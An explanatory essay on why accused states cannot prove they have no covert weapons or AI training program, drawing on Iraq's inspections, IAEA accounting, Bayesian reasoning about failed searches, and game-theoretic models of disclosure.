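# Why an accused state cannot prove the absence of a covert weapons or AI program

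## What it means to verify that a weapon or program is absent

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles that the United Nations had ordered it to give up under supervision. In a 1997 letter quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq admitted that it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction. In March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, chiefly on the ground that Iraq still had such weapons, although it did not.

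Charles Duelfer, the chief US weapons inspector, concluded in October 2004 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when it was invaded, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). His team, the Iraq Survey Group, found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpile.

Iraq is the best-known case of a general problem. A government accused of having a secret weapons program can show inspectors what is in its factories and bases, but it has no comparable way to show them that the program doesn't exist. Part of the difficulty is logical, though less than people tend to assume.

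### One find against a whole country

Proving that a covert program exists takes much less evidence than proving that none does. An inspector who opens a bunker and finds a production line for nerve agent has settled the matter. Each empty bunker, however, adds only slight support to the claim that there is no program anywhere in the country. To prove that claim by search alone, inspectors would have to look everywhere the program could be.

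Absence can be proved when everywhere the thing could be has been searched. Anyone can prove that there is no elephant in the kitchen by looking, so the common claim that nobody can prove a negative is too strong. An accusation against a state concerns a particular country at a particular time, so a complete search could in principle prove that a weapon or program is absent. In practice, a country is too large to search completely. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) carried out more than 400 inspections there at more than 300 sites in 11 weeks, nearly always with prompt access. Its chairman, Hans Blix (2003), still reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that his inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq.

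Inspectors visit sites one after another, so a state can truck an item from a site they have not yet searched to one they have already searched. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) warned that banned stocks might be underground or in mobile units.

A program is harder to rule out than a weapon because it may consist of little more than people and what they know. Partly for this reason, UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of everyone who had worked on its old programs. Blix said that if those people had moved to civilian jobs, it would lend some support to Iraq's claim that the work had stopped. It would not have been proof, because they could have returned to weapons work later.

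### Proof, and confidence high enough to act on

Strictly proving that a weapon or program is absent would require ruling out every place it could be hidden. Inspectors work to a lower standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead.

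The IAEA still issues findings of absence. For a state that has accepted its wider inspection rights, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It bases this on a review of everything it knows about the state, in which it finds no sign of diversion from declared stocks, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activity anywhere else. The agency is inferring absence from a lack of signs, and the strength of that inference depends on how likely the search was to find signs if there were any.

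Some governments have argued that the IAEA should not try to verify absence at all, because a negative cannot be proved. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, cites Iraq as a counterexample in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative, even with the exceptional powers it had in Iraq. It looked for indications of a revived nuclear weapons program, found none, and correctly concluded with high confidence that Iraq had not restarted one.

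The example is a good one, but it isn't enough on its own. If a state has no program, inspectors will be right to report finding nothing, however poor their search was. Before 1991, the same agency had failed to detect the nuclear program that Iraq did have. Its record in 2003 is more impressive because by then it was looking for undeclared work and had the access this required.

How much confidence is enough depends on the decision it will inform. Rockwood mentions that if the agency is sure a state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, it can cut its visits to an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. A mistake there would matter, but a mistake would matter far more when a government is deciding whether to lift sanctions or go to war, so that government may reasonably want far more evidence. An accused state that cannot prove it has no program may therefore still be able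 to supply enough evidence for a rival to act as though it had none.

### Declarations and ledgers

Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of the weapons, materials, sites or computing hardware it holds or has held. To judge whether the accused state complies, the verifier, which may be an international body or a rival state, tests the declaration for correctness (the things in it are as described) and completeness (it omits nothing that belonged in it). Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places and counting what is there. To confirm completeness, they would have to establish that the state left nothing out, which is the same problem as verifying absence.

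For about twenty years the IAEA put most of its effort into correctness. Rockwood is firm that this was a habit rather than a legal limit, because the agency always had the right to check for undeclared material but mostly did not use it outside declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine program in 1991 exposed the mistake. Baker (2023) reviewed the whole history of nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that the system built around declared facilities had repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons program involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

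A material balance avoids part of the difficulty. It is a ledger in which everything a state made or imported must equal what it used, destroyed or still has. The verifier tries to follow every shell from the factory to its end instead of searching the country for shells. If a state declares that it made 100 chemical shells and imported none, the shells it used, destroyed and still has must add up to 100.

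| Entry | Shells |
|---|---|
| Made | 100 |
| Fired in war | 60 |
| Destroyed before witnesses | 30 |
| Still in storage | 0 |
| Unaccounted for | 10 |

Ten shells that are "unaccounted for" are a gap in the records and may not exist. Gunners may have fired them without logging it, or the factory may have made 90 and reported 100 to meet a quota. The army may have blown them up with no inspectors present, which inspectors call unilateral destruction. The shells may also still be hidden. Blix said of Iraq's missing chemical agent that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that the possibility remained. *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003) reported that he was still making the same point in June 2003, after the invasion.

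The IAEA does this sum for nuclear material with a formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the stock at the start of the accounting period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. For the shells, MUF is (0 + 100 − 90) − 0 = 10. Where a site handles separate items that people can count, the agency expects zero and investigates any other result. Where a site handles powders and liquids, the agency expects a gap, because every measurement has some error and some material stays in the equipment.

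Measurement error can make plutonium appear to be missing even when an operator has diverted none. The IAEA's benchmark for this error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 percent, expressed as one standard deviation. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium in a period, the error is roughly 8 kilograms, and the IAEA says it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that amount. So careful accounting alone can't always distinguish an innocent operator from one who has diverted enough for a weapon.

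The total at the top of the ledger in the example also comes from the state itself. If the state had made 120 shells and declared only 100, every entry could balance while 20 shells stayed hidden. In its *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq before UNMOVIC did, warned that many of its balances rested on totals that Iraq had supplied and nobody had fully checked. For biological weapons, it declined to present a balance at all because it had no firm basis for either side of one. A balanced ledger is weak evidence of a complete declaration unless the verifier can check the total independently, for example against suppliers' sales records.

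Standing access can fill some of the gaps in the ledger. It consists of inspection rights that a state has agreed to in advance and that inspectors use routinely, not only after an accusation. In the nuclear field, it comes mainly from an additional protocol, which a state adds to its basic agreement with the IAEA. Rockwood explains that the basic agreement lets the agency check whether a state's declaration is complete, but gives it few tools for doing so beyond special inspections. The protocol routinely gives the agency more information and access to more places. Baker adds that a protocol makes it politically much easier to visit a suspect site.

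Some governments object that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared activity but has no right to search for them, according to Rockwood. Blix, who ran the IAEA before he ran UNMOVIC, had criticized that idea in 1995, comparing it to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

### Who has to prove what

Iraqi officials wanted to be treated like defendants in a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof and the defendant need not produce any evidence. Blix rejected this. He told the Security Council that a person accused of possessing illegal weapons may be acquitted for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence if it wants others to believe they are gone.

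Under a disarmament order, the state has to disclose and the verifier has to check. In August 1998, Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof to UNSCOM by demanding that it either show that Iraq retained banned items or certify that Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, arguing that shifting the burden would make serious error likely because "it is Iraq which controls access to the most fundamental information". Inspectors in a closed country often can't find out what happened without the state's records, whereas police investigating a murder can usually do so without the defendant's.

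Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in 2003, came close to saying that an accused state is guilty until it proves otherwise. In an interview that the IAEA (2003) summarized, he said that the Iraqis had to "prove their innocence" because the Security Council had already found Iraq in material breach of its obligations. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, was more careful, saying that UNMOVIC presumed neither that banned items existed nor that they did not.

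Blix's version fits what inspectors do. A criminal court must convict or acquit, but an inspector who lacks evidence can report that the absence of an item "is not assured". Such a report does not find the state guilty, but it leaves the question unresolved, and governments decide what consequences the state will face as a result. Iraq faced years of sanctions and then an invasion.

UNSCOM's argument for placing the burden of proof on the state is strong if the state has the information, but much weaker if the records burned or never existed. Blix acknowledged that Iraq might not always find it easy to produce evidence, but he held that finding it was still not the inspectors' task.

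### What a training cluster is

The AI version of the problem concerns a training cluster, which is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers as it processes a large amount of data. For the most capable models, this takes far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a useful time, so developers split the work across thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI computing as large-scale when it uses thousands of chips for several months.

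Besides the chips, the site needs a fast network to connect them, because each chip keeps passing results to the others. The chips draw a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the site needs a large power supply and cooling system. It also needs staff, from the technicians who replace failed parts to the researchers who write the training code.

A state might be accused of hiding an AI program if it had agreed with other governments to limit training. Baker and colleagues discuss rules such as a cap on the number of operations used to train a model, or compulsory safety tests before a developer deploys it widely. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattack. Governments might want such rules because they fear that AI will make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or that people will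 lose control of it. But a government that kept to the limits while its rival cheated would fall behind in a technology with military uses. Each would therefore have reason to watch the other closely, and a shipment of chips that matches no declared site, or a model better than the declared hardware should allow, might be enough to prompt an accusation.

The verifier's job would then divide much as it does for weapons. Baker and colleagues separate checking that the declared uses of AI computing follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, a verifier would have to account for all the work done at known data centers and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Showing that a country has no undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers it has not reported to the verifier, is the same problem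 Iraq had with its shells.

A shell full of mustard agent is itself a violation, but a data center looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Even finding an undeclared data center might not show that a state broke the agreement, unless the agreement required the state to declare it.

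## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there

Probability theory lets us calculate exactly how much a search that finds no weapons program should lower suspicion. The result contradicts the popular maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, used the maxim "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" at NATO headquarters in Brussels on 6 June 2002. A reporter had asked him how the real situation could be worse than the facts showed. According to the US Department of Defense transcript, *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6* (2002), he spoke of "unknown unknowns" and answered that countries with large intelligence services had missed significant events for years, in some cases for as many as 13.

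The astronomer Carl Sagan had already used the maxim against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any, as the philosopher Christopher Stephens recounts in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011). Stephens reads Rumsfeld's remark as a comment on the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons in Iraq. But the inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so there was no search to comment on when Rumsfeld spoke in June 2002. The timing matters because the maxim is much easier to defend when nobody has been looking.

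The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is correct in strict logic, since a failed search does not prove that there was nothing to find. But governments that accuse each other of hiding weapons are usually arguing about what is probable.

### Bayes' rule and a failed search

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability after a new observation. In words, take the probability that a hypothesis had before the observation, multiply it by how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and divide by how probable the observation was overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and O for the observation:

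P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

H is the hypothesis that the accused state has a program, and O is a search that finds nothing. P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(H | O), "the probability of H given O", is the posterior.

Suppose that an accuser starts out 50% sure that the program exists. Inspectors then make a search that would find a real program 80% of the time, so it would miss one 20% of the time. If there is no program, they find nothing every time (assuming that they never mistake a milk factory for a weapons plant). The overall probability of finding nothing adds up both cases:

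P(H | O) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17

If 50 of 100 accused states have a covert program and inspectors catch 40 of them, the inspectors find nothing in the other 60. Ten of those 60 have a program. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability that a state has a program from 50% to about 17%.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the probability of an observation if the program exists, divided by its probability if the program does not exist. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. In this search, the probability of finding nothing is 0.2 if the program exists and 1 if it does not, so the ratio is 0.2 and even odds become 1 to 5. A ratio below 1 lowers suspicion, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

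Stephens shows that the result does not depend on these particular numbers. If inspectors are more likely to see signs of a program when one exists than when none does, then they are more likely to see no signs when there is no program, so seeing none must lower suspicion. The only exception is an accuser who was certain from the start. The maxim is therefore false for any search that had a real chance of success.

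Finding nothing can still be very weak evidence that nothing is there. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose 2009 paper on the subject Stephens cites, distinguishes whether an absence is evidence from how strong that evidence is. His main example is fossils. Finding a fossil halfway in form between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one is some evidence that they don't. But few animals fossilize, and people dig up few of those that do. Paleontologists would probably fail to find the fossil whether or not the species shared an ancestor, so their failure is very weak evidence.

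Concealment can make a failed weapons search weak evidence that there are no weapons. If the accuser thinks the state hides things so well that the search had only a 10% chance of success, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and finding nothing lowers suspicion from 50% to just 47%. Rumsfeld's stories about events that intelligence services discovered a decade late give reason to think the chance of success is low, and they are a better argument than the maxim he drew from them.

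By the same arithmetic, a find is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose the 80% search also raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent countries. A find then raises the accuser's confidence that there is a program from 50% to 94%, while finding nothing raises confidence that there is none from 50% to only 83%. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) shows that, starting from even odds, a positive result from any test that does better than chance is stronger evidence than a negative one if the test is better at avoiding false alarms than at catching real cases. Most weapons inspections fit that description fairly well.

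### Searches that fail together

Repeating a weak search can make up for its weakness. If a program exists and each search has a 50% chance of finding it, five independent searches will all miss it only once in 32 times. Independent here means that a miss by one search doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. If the program was initially thought 50% likely to exist, five such failures lower that probability to about 3%.

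A state hiding a program will try to make the searches fail together. It might bury the plant too deep for any of the inspectors' instruments, or recruit someone in the inspectors' office to pass on the schedule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a guilty state has one such method and that it defeats all five searches. The probability of finding nothing, if the program exists, is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32, or 0.225, and suspicion stays at 18%.

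Repeating the same kind of search helps little. Even after an unlimited number of such searches, suspicion would still be 17%, because of the 20% chance that none of them could ever have worked. A sixth search like the others lowers suspicion by less than one percentage point. A sixth search with the same 50% chance of success, but which the concealment method cannot defeat, lowers it to 10%. So we can't multiply the chances of a miss across the more than 400 inspections that UNMOVIC had made in Iraq by mid-February 2003 as if those inspections were independent.

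One example is the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should give off a sound signal under water, but two ships listened for 31 days without hearing either. The French accident investigators later asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to combine all the failed searches into one probability map, and *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes that work.

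Earlier crashes suggested that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing close enough had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. Stone and colleagues gave the lower figure three quarters of the weight and used 77%.

They made a similar allowance for the search of the ocean surface, in which aircraft looked for almost six days before finding any debris. Such a long failure seemed unlikely given their calculations, so they assigned a 70% chance to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. Like the 20% in the example above, this stops repeated failures from counting for too much.

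Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after searching for one week where the map indicated. It lay in an area where ships had already listened thoroughly for the plane's two beacons, both of which had apparently failed. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh points out that if the searchers had ruled that area out as already searched, they would not have found the plane.

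The missing airliner was an easier target than a secret program because nobody was hiding it and it was certainly within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. Each failed search could therefore only shift probability from one patch of seabed to another. When inspectors search for a program and find nothing, some of the probability should shift to the possibility that no program exists.

### When no search can lower suspicion

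In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone and colleagues wrote that they should have tracked the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons together, which would also have given them the probability that the beacons had failed. An accuser can likewise assess together whether a program exists and how it might be hidden.

| What may be true | Before any search | After five failures |
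|---|---|---|
| Program exists, and the method defeats every search | 10% | 16% |
| Program exists, without such a method | 40% | 2% |
| No program | 50% | 82% |

An accuser who reacts to the five failures by saying "they must be hiding it well" is therefore partly right, because the probability of a well-hidden program has risen from 10% to 16%. But the probability that there is no program has risen by the same factor, and the total probability that a program exists has fallen by almost two thirds.

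If the accuser is sure that the state can defeat any search, finding nothing is equally probable with or without a program. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and suspicion stays at 50% however many searches find nothing. In Stephens's example, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by, but it is no evidence if you are staying there with a friend who always covers up the tracks.

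An accuser is more likely to raise the estimate of the state's skill at concealment after each failed search than to claim at the outset that its concealment is perfect. Eventually, every result looks like what a guilty state would have produced. Some revision is legitimate, as the table shows, but Bayes' rule determines how much. Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 50% chance that a program exists, and an 80% chance that a search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the accuser has to lower the probability that the program exists to 17%. An accuser who instead decides afterwards that the search must have had only a 10% chance of finding it is using the accusation as evidence for itself.

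In the first example, the accuser should expect a 40% chance of finding something, which would raise suspicion to 100%, and a 60% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 17%. The average of these two levels, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%, where suspicion began. In any search, the weighted average must equal the starting level, so if finding something would raise suspicion, finding nothing must lower it.

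Rumsfeld came close to breaking the rule on 15 January 2003, when UN inspectors were back in Iraq and had reported no "smoking gun". In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 15 Jan Rumsfeld And Gen. Myers* (2003), he said that their failure to find new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation". The failure was evidence against the possibility that Iraq had weapons and was cooperating, since Iraq would then have led the inspectors to them. That made it more probable that Iraq was hiding weapons, which was the only possibility Rumsfeld mentioned, but it also raised the probability that Iraq had none by at least as large a factor.

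In February 1942, a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out to Earl Warren, the California politician who later became chief justice, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to a passage by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. A disciplined network of saboteurs might well have held back, but loyal citizens were even more likely to commit no sabotage, so its absence could not be evidence that such a network existed.

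An absence can justify suspicion when it would be surprising if nothing were being hidden. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. According to Yates in *The silence that speaks*, Flyorov concluded that the Allies were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, and his reasoning was sound, because physicists with no secret to keep would have gone on publishing about the most exciting topic in their field. The silence was therefore much more likely if there was a secret program than if there was not, which means the likelihood ratio was well above 1.

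### Missing records

Whether an accused state that cannot produce records resembles Flyorov's case or Warren's depends on what records an innocent state could have produced. Suppose a state once had banned weapons and says it destroyed them in secret, as Iraq did in 1991. The accuser is again 50% sure that the state kept them, and the state has no records of the destruction.

Suppose a state says it destroyed its weapons in secret but has no records of doing so, and its accuser starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it kept them. If the state kept the weapons, there was no destruction to record, so the chance of having no records is 100% (leaving forgery aside). If a government that really did destroy its weapons in secret would leave no records 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the missing records raise the accuser's estimate only from 50% to 53%.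 If the accuser believes instead that genuine destruction would go unrecorded only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the same missing records raise the estimate to 91%.

These two readings are based on the same observations and differ only in the probability that a government would secretly destroy its weapons and keep no record. An accuser can argue that armies write everything down, and that a state under orders to disarm has every reason to keep proof that it did. The state can reply that a secret operation is meant to leave no records. Both arguments are about how a particular government behaves, and Bayes' rule cannot show which is right.

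A search result does not make the disagreement go away. If the search and the records are independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply, and an accuser who starts at 50% ends up at one of these figures:

| Chance that the search would have found the weapons | Destruction goes unrecorded 90% of the time | Destruction goes unrecorded 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 67% |
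| 10% | 50% | 90% |

So an accuser who takes the harsher view of the records can end up more suspicious than at the start, even after a good search finds nothing.

The possibility of forgery makes it harder for an innocent state to clear itself. Suppose that genuine destruction goes unrecorded 10% of the time and that a guilty state could produce convincing fakes half the time. If a state has no records, the probability that it is guilty is then 83%, slightly lower than the 91% it would be if forgery were impossible. But handing over genuine records lowers the probability of guilt only from 50% to 36%, whereas without the risk of forgery it would clear the state.

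A missing entry is stronger evidence that something did not happen when the record is expected to be complete. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a railway timetable. If it lists no stop at Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. In one of their experiments, 72 students judged arguments from a timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes, and newspaper archives that might mention a secret treaty. The students gave a missing entry different weight depending on the source. Records of a secret demolition in the desert are likely to be far less complete than a timetable, though an accuser may assume that the army kept full records.

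It also matters who fails to answer. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) gave 325 British participants short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a worse sign when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when lying was illegal where the question was asked. A model based on Bayes' rule predicted almost all the variation in their average answers. Someone who assumes that a dictatorship's central government knows everything will treat its silence like the finance minister's. But if the officials don't know what became of the weapons, their silence is more like the junior member's, and is weaker evidence against them.

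### How people reason from absent data

Experiments can test whether people follow Bayes' rule when something is missing. Hsu (2010), in *When something is missing*, gives the example of a drinker who only orders light beer. Each order fits the general rule that people in pubs drink both light and dark beer, so no single evening shows that this person is an exception, and an observer has to notice that they never order dark beer.

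*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) tested how people interpret not having seen an event. They can conclude that it is possible but has not happened yet, or that it never happens. By Bayes' rule, the choice should depend on how surprising the absence is. In two experiments that varied this, participants judged some absences to be coincidence and others to reflect a real pattern, in line with a simple Bayesian model.

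People also seem to take account of why evidence is missing. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 100 students to imagine that they were scientists on an unexplored island, and showed them 20 small birds that all had "plaxium blood". Some students were told that the expedition only had time to sample small birds. Others were told that it had screened animals for plaxium blood and sampled only those that had it. The students in the screening group were less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium blood, since the screening should have detected it. By the same reasoning, if inspectors see only the sites that a state has chosen to show them, the lack of findings from other sites is not evidence that nothing is there.

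These results are encouraging about ordinary reasoning, but the participants had nothing at stake and no adversary choosing what they saw. *Making Absence Visible*, a 2026 paper on recognizing missing information, is less encouraging. It reviews findings that people notice what is present more readily than what is absent, and often overlook a gap unless someone has told them what to expect. A declaration tells inspectors what to expect. If a state had not declared that it made a hundred shells, inspectors who counted ninety would not know that ten were missing.

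### Where the probabilities come from

Bayes' rule calculates probabilities from other probabilities, which have to come from somewhere else. Stephens concedes that his argument shows only which way a failed search should move belief, not how far.

Most obviously, the conclusion depends on the prior, which is how likely a government thought a program was before the search. Two governments can agree that a search had an 80% chance of finding a program if one existed and still disagree about whether one exists. If one government was 90% sure of a program beforehand and the other 10% sure, finding nothing lowers their estimates to 64% and 2%. Whether either figure is low enough to rule out an attack depends on what the government fears.

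Inspectors can try to measure their chance of detection. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper who smells no durian, a famously pungent fruit, and wonders whether the store has none or her nose has stopped working. She sniffs a mandarin, smells it, and concludes that there are no durians. Inspectors can likewise test their instruments on material whose location they know. Even so, Stone and colleagues never assumed that a sensor had more than a 90% chance of detection because, they warn, manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their equipment.

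Testing whether an instrument works is easier than testing whether it works against a government trying to evade it. The historical record is of limited help because it contains only the programs that somebody eventually discovered. If inspectors caught eight of the ten secret programs now known, their success rate would appear to be 80%, but if there were ten more that nobody ever found, the true rate would be 40%. For hidden AI data centers there is hardly any record, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies could detect.

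Before inspections begin, an accuser can at least write down its estimates of how likely they are to detect a program if one exists, including the chance that a single trick would defeat them all. The state may dispute those numbers, but both sides will know in advance how much finding nothing should count as evidence that there is no program.

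## Why an innocent state may be unable or unwilling to clear itself

A state accused of a secret weapons program will almost always deny it, whether or not the program exists. A guilty state faces no penalty for lying, and the lie may ward off sanctions or an attack. Because guilty and innocent states are equally likely to deny the accusation, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly others suspect the state. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk.

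Evidence is more convincing when others can check it, but a state may not have such evidence or may not want to show it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when an innocent state will disclose such evidence.

### When silence counts as a confession

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches the same result.

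Suppose four states have 0, 10, 20 and 30 banned shells. Each has a record that proves its number, and it can hide the record but not alter it. A verifier knows the four possible numbers and punishes each state according to how many shells it expects that state to have.

If all four states hide their records, the verifier expects each to have 15 shells, the average. The states with 0 and 10 would do better to publish, so they do. That leaves the states with 20 and 30, and the verifier now expects each of them to have 25. The state with 20 therefore publishes too, and the verifier can conclude that the last state has 30.

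Economists call this process unraveling. The innocent state has the most to gain from publishing its records, so a verifier is right to treat silence as a sign of guilt, but only if publishing has no downside for the state, the records can't be forged, and the verifier knows that every state has them.

### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back forecasts that would move the share price without changing what the company later earns. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and appear to have none.

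The same uncertainty stops the unraveling among states. Suppose there are 80 states, 20 with each number of shells, and that half of each group has no records.

| Shells per state | States with records | What those states do | States without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Publish | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | Publish | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | Stay silent | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | Stay silent | 10 |

The 60 silent states have 1,100 shells in total, or about 18 each, so a state that can prove it has 20 is now better off saying nothing. The verifier also estimates that each of the ten states with no shells and no records has about 18, which is wrong but reasonable given what it knows.

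A state that destroyed its weapons without keeping records, as Iraq said it had, is in the position Dye described, since it cannot disclose what it does not have. This explanation helps the state only if the verifier accepts that the records may never have existed. A verifier who is sure that they exist will, like Milgrom's buyer, infer guilt from the state's failure to produce them.

An innocent state can't easily prove that it has no records, because that would mean proving another absence. Guilty states also have a strong motive to claim that their records burned.

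### Doubt as a deterrent

A state with enemies may not want to prove that it is unarmed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes and cost very little, so neither error nor expense explains why a state would turn them away.

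The big power's leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack; a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small state is armed; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small state is probably unarmed. Suppose that an opportunist would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 3 by attacking an armed one. The opportunist will then attack only if the chance that the state is armed is below 25%. An opportunist who thinks an unarmed state is 30% likely to be armed will therefore not attack it, but will attack if inspectors prove that it has no weapons.

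If only unarmed states refused inspections, refusing would show that a state was unarmed, so armed states must have a reason to refuse too. In the model, the big power fears that the small state's leader might pass weapons to terrorists, and inspectors cannot see a leader's intentions. If a state reveals its weapons, the big power may conclude that the state has such a leader and attack. Armed and unarmed states therefore both refuse inspections, and the big power learns nothing from the refusal.

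Baliga and Sjöström call this outcome full ambiguity. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. In another equilibrium of the model, the small state's weapons, or lack of them, always become known. The small state then always tries to arm, because it knows that an opportunist will attack it if it is unarmed. Forcing inspections on weak states can therefore encourage them to seek weapons. When weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive to develop, even the big power can be better off tolerating some doubt.

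In a third equilibrium, opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks send a conciliatory message to discourage the small state from arming. A small state that receives the demand tries to arm and admits inspectors only if it succeeds. If it refuses inspections, the opportunist concludes that it failed to arm, and attacks.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein's Iraq as an unarmed state that encouraged doubt about whether it had weapons. They suggest that Israel may use ambiguity about its nuclear weapons for a different purpose, to deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. Their model depends on an enemy who would attack a state for being weak, but the United States justified invading Iraq by claiming that it had banned weapons. If doubt protected Iraq, it more likely did so against a neighbor such as Iran.

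### What else inspectors see

An innocent state may also keep inspectors out to protect secrets unrelated to banned weapons. In the early 1930s, the British government opposed arms inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that the head of the navy ministry did not want to expose the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

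Coe and Vaynman explain such refusals with a model in which one state could arm in secret and another rewards it for not doing so. The first state will keep the bargain only if cheating puts enough of the reward at risk. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward on offer, and k is the cost of trying to arm. G measures how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The expression in brackets is the chance that the state loses the reward, either because it finishes the weapon and everyone knows or because monitors catch the work in progress.

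With λ at 10%, S at 10, G at 50 and k at 1, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon is more valuable, with G at 90, the required chance rises to 78%. This is why a state that could quickly build a nuclear weapon needs closer monitoring than one that could only add slowly to its fleet of warships.

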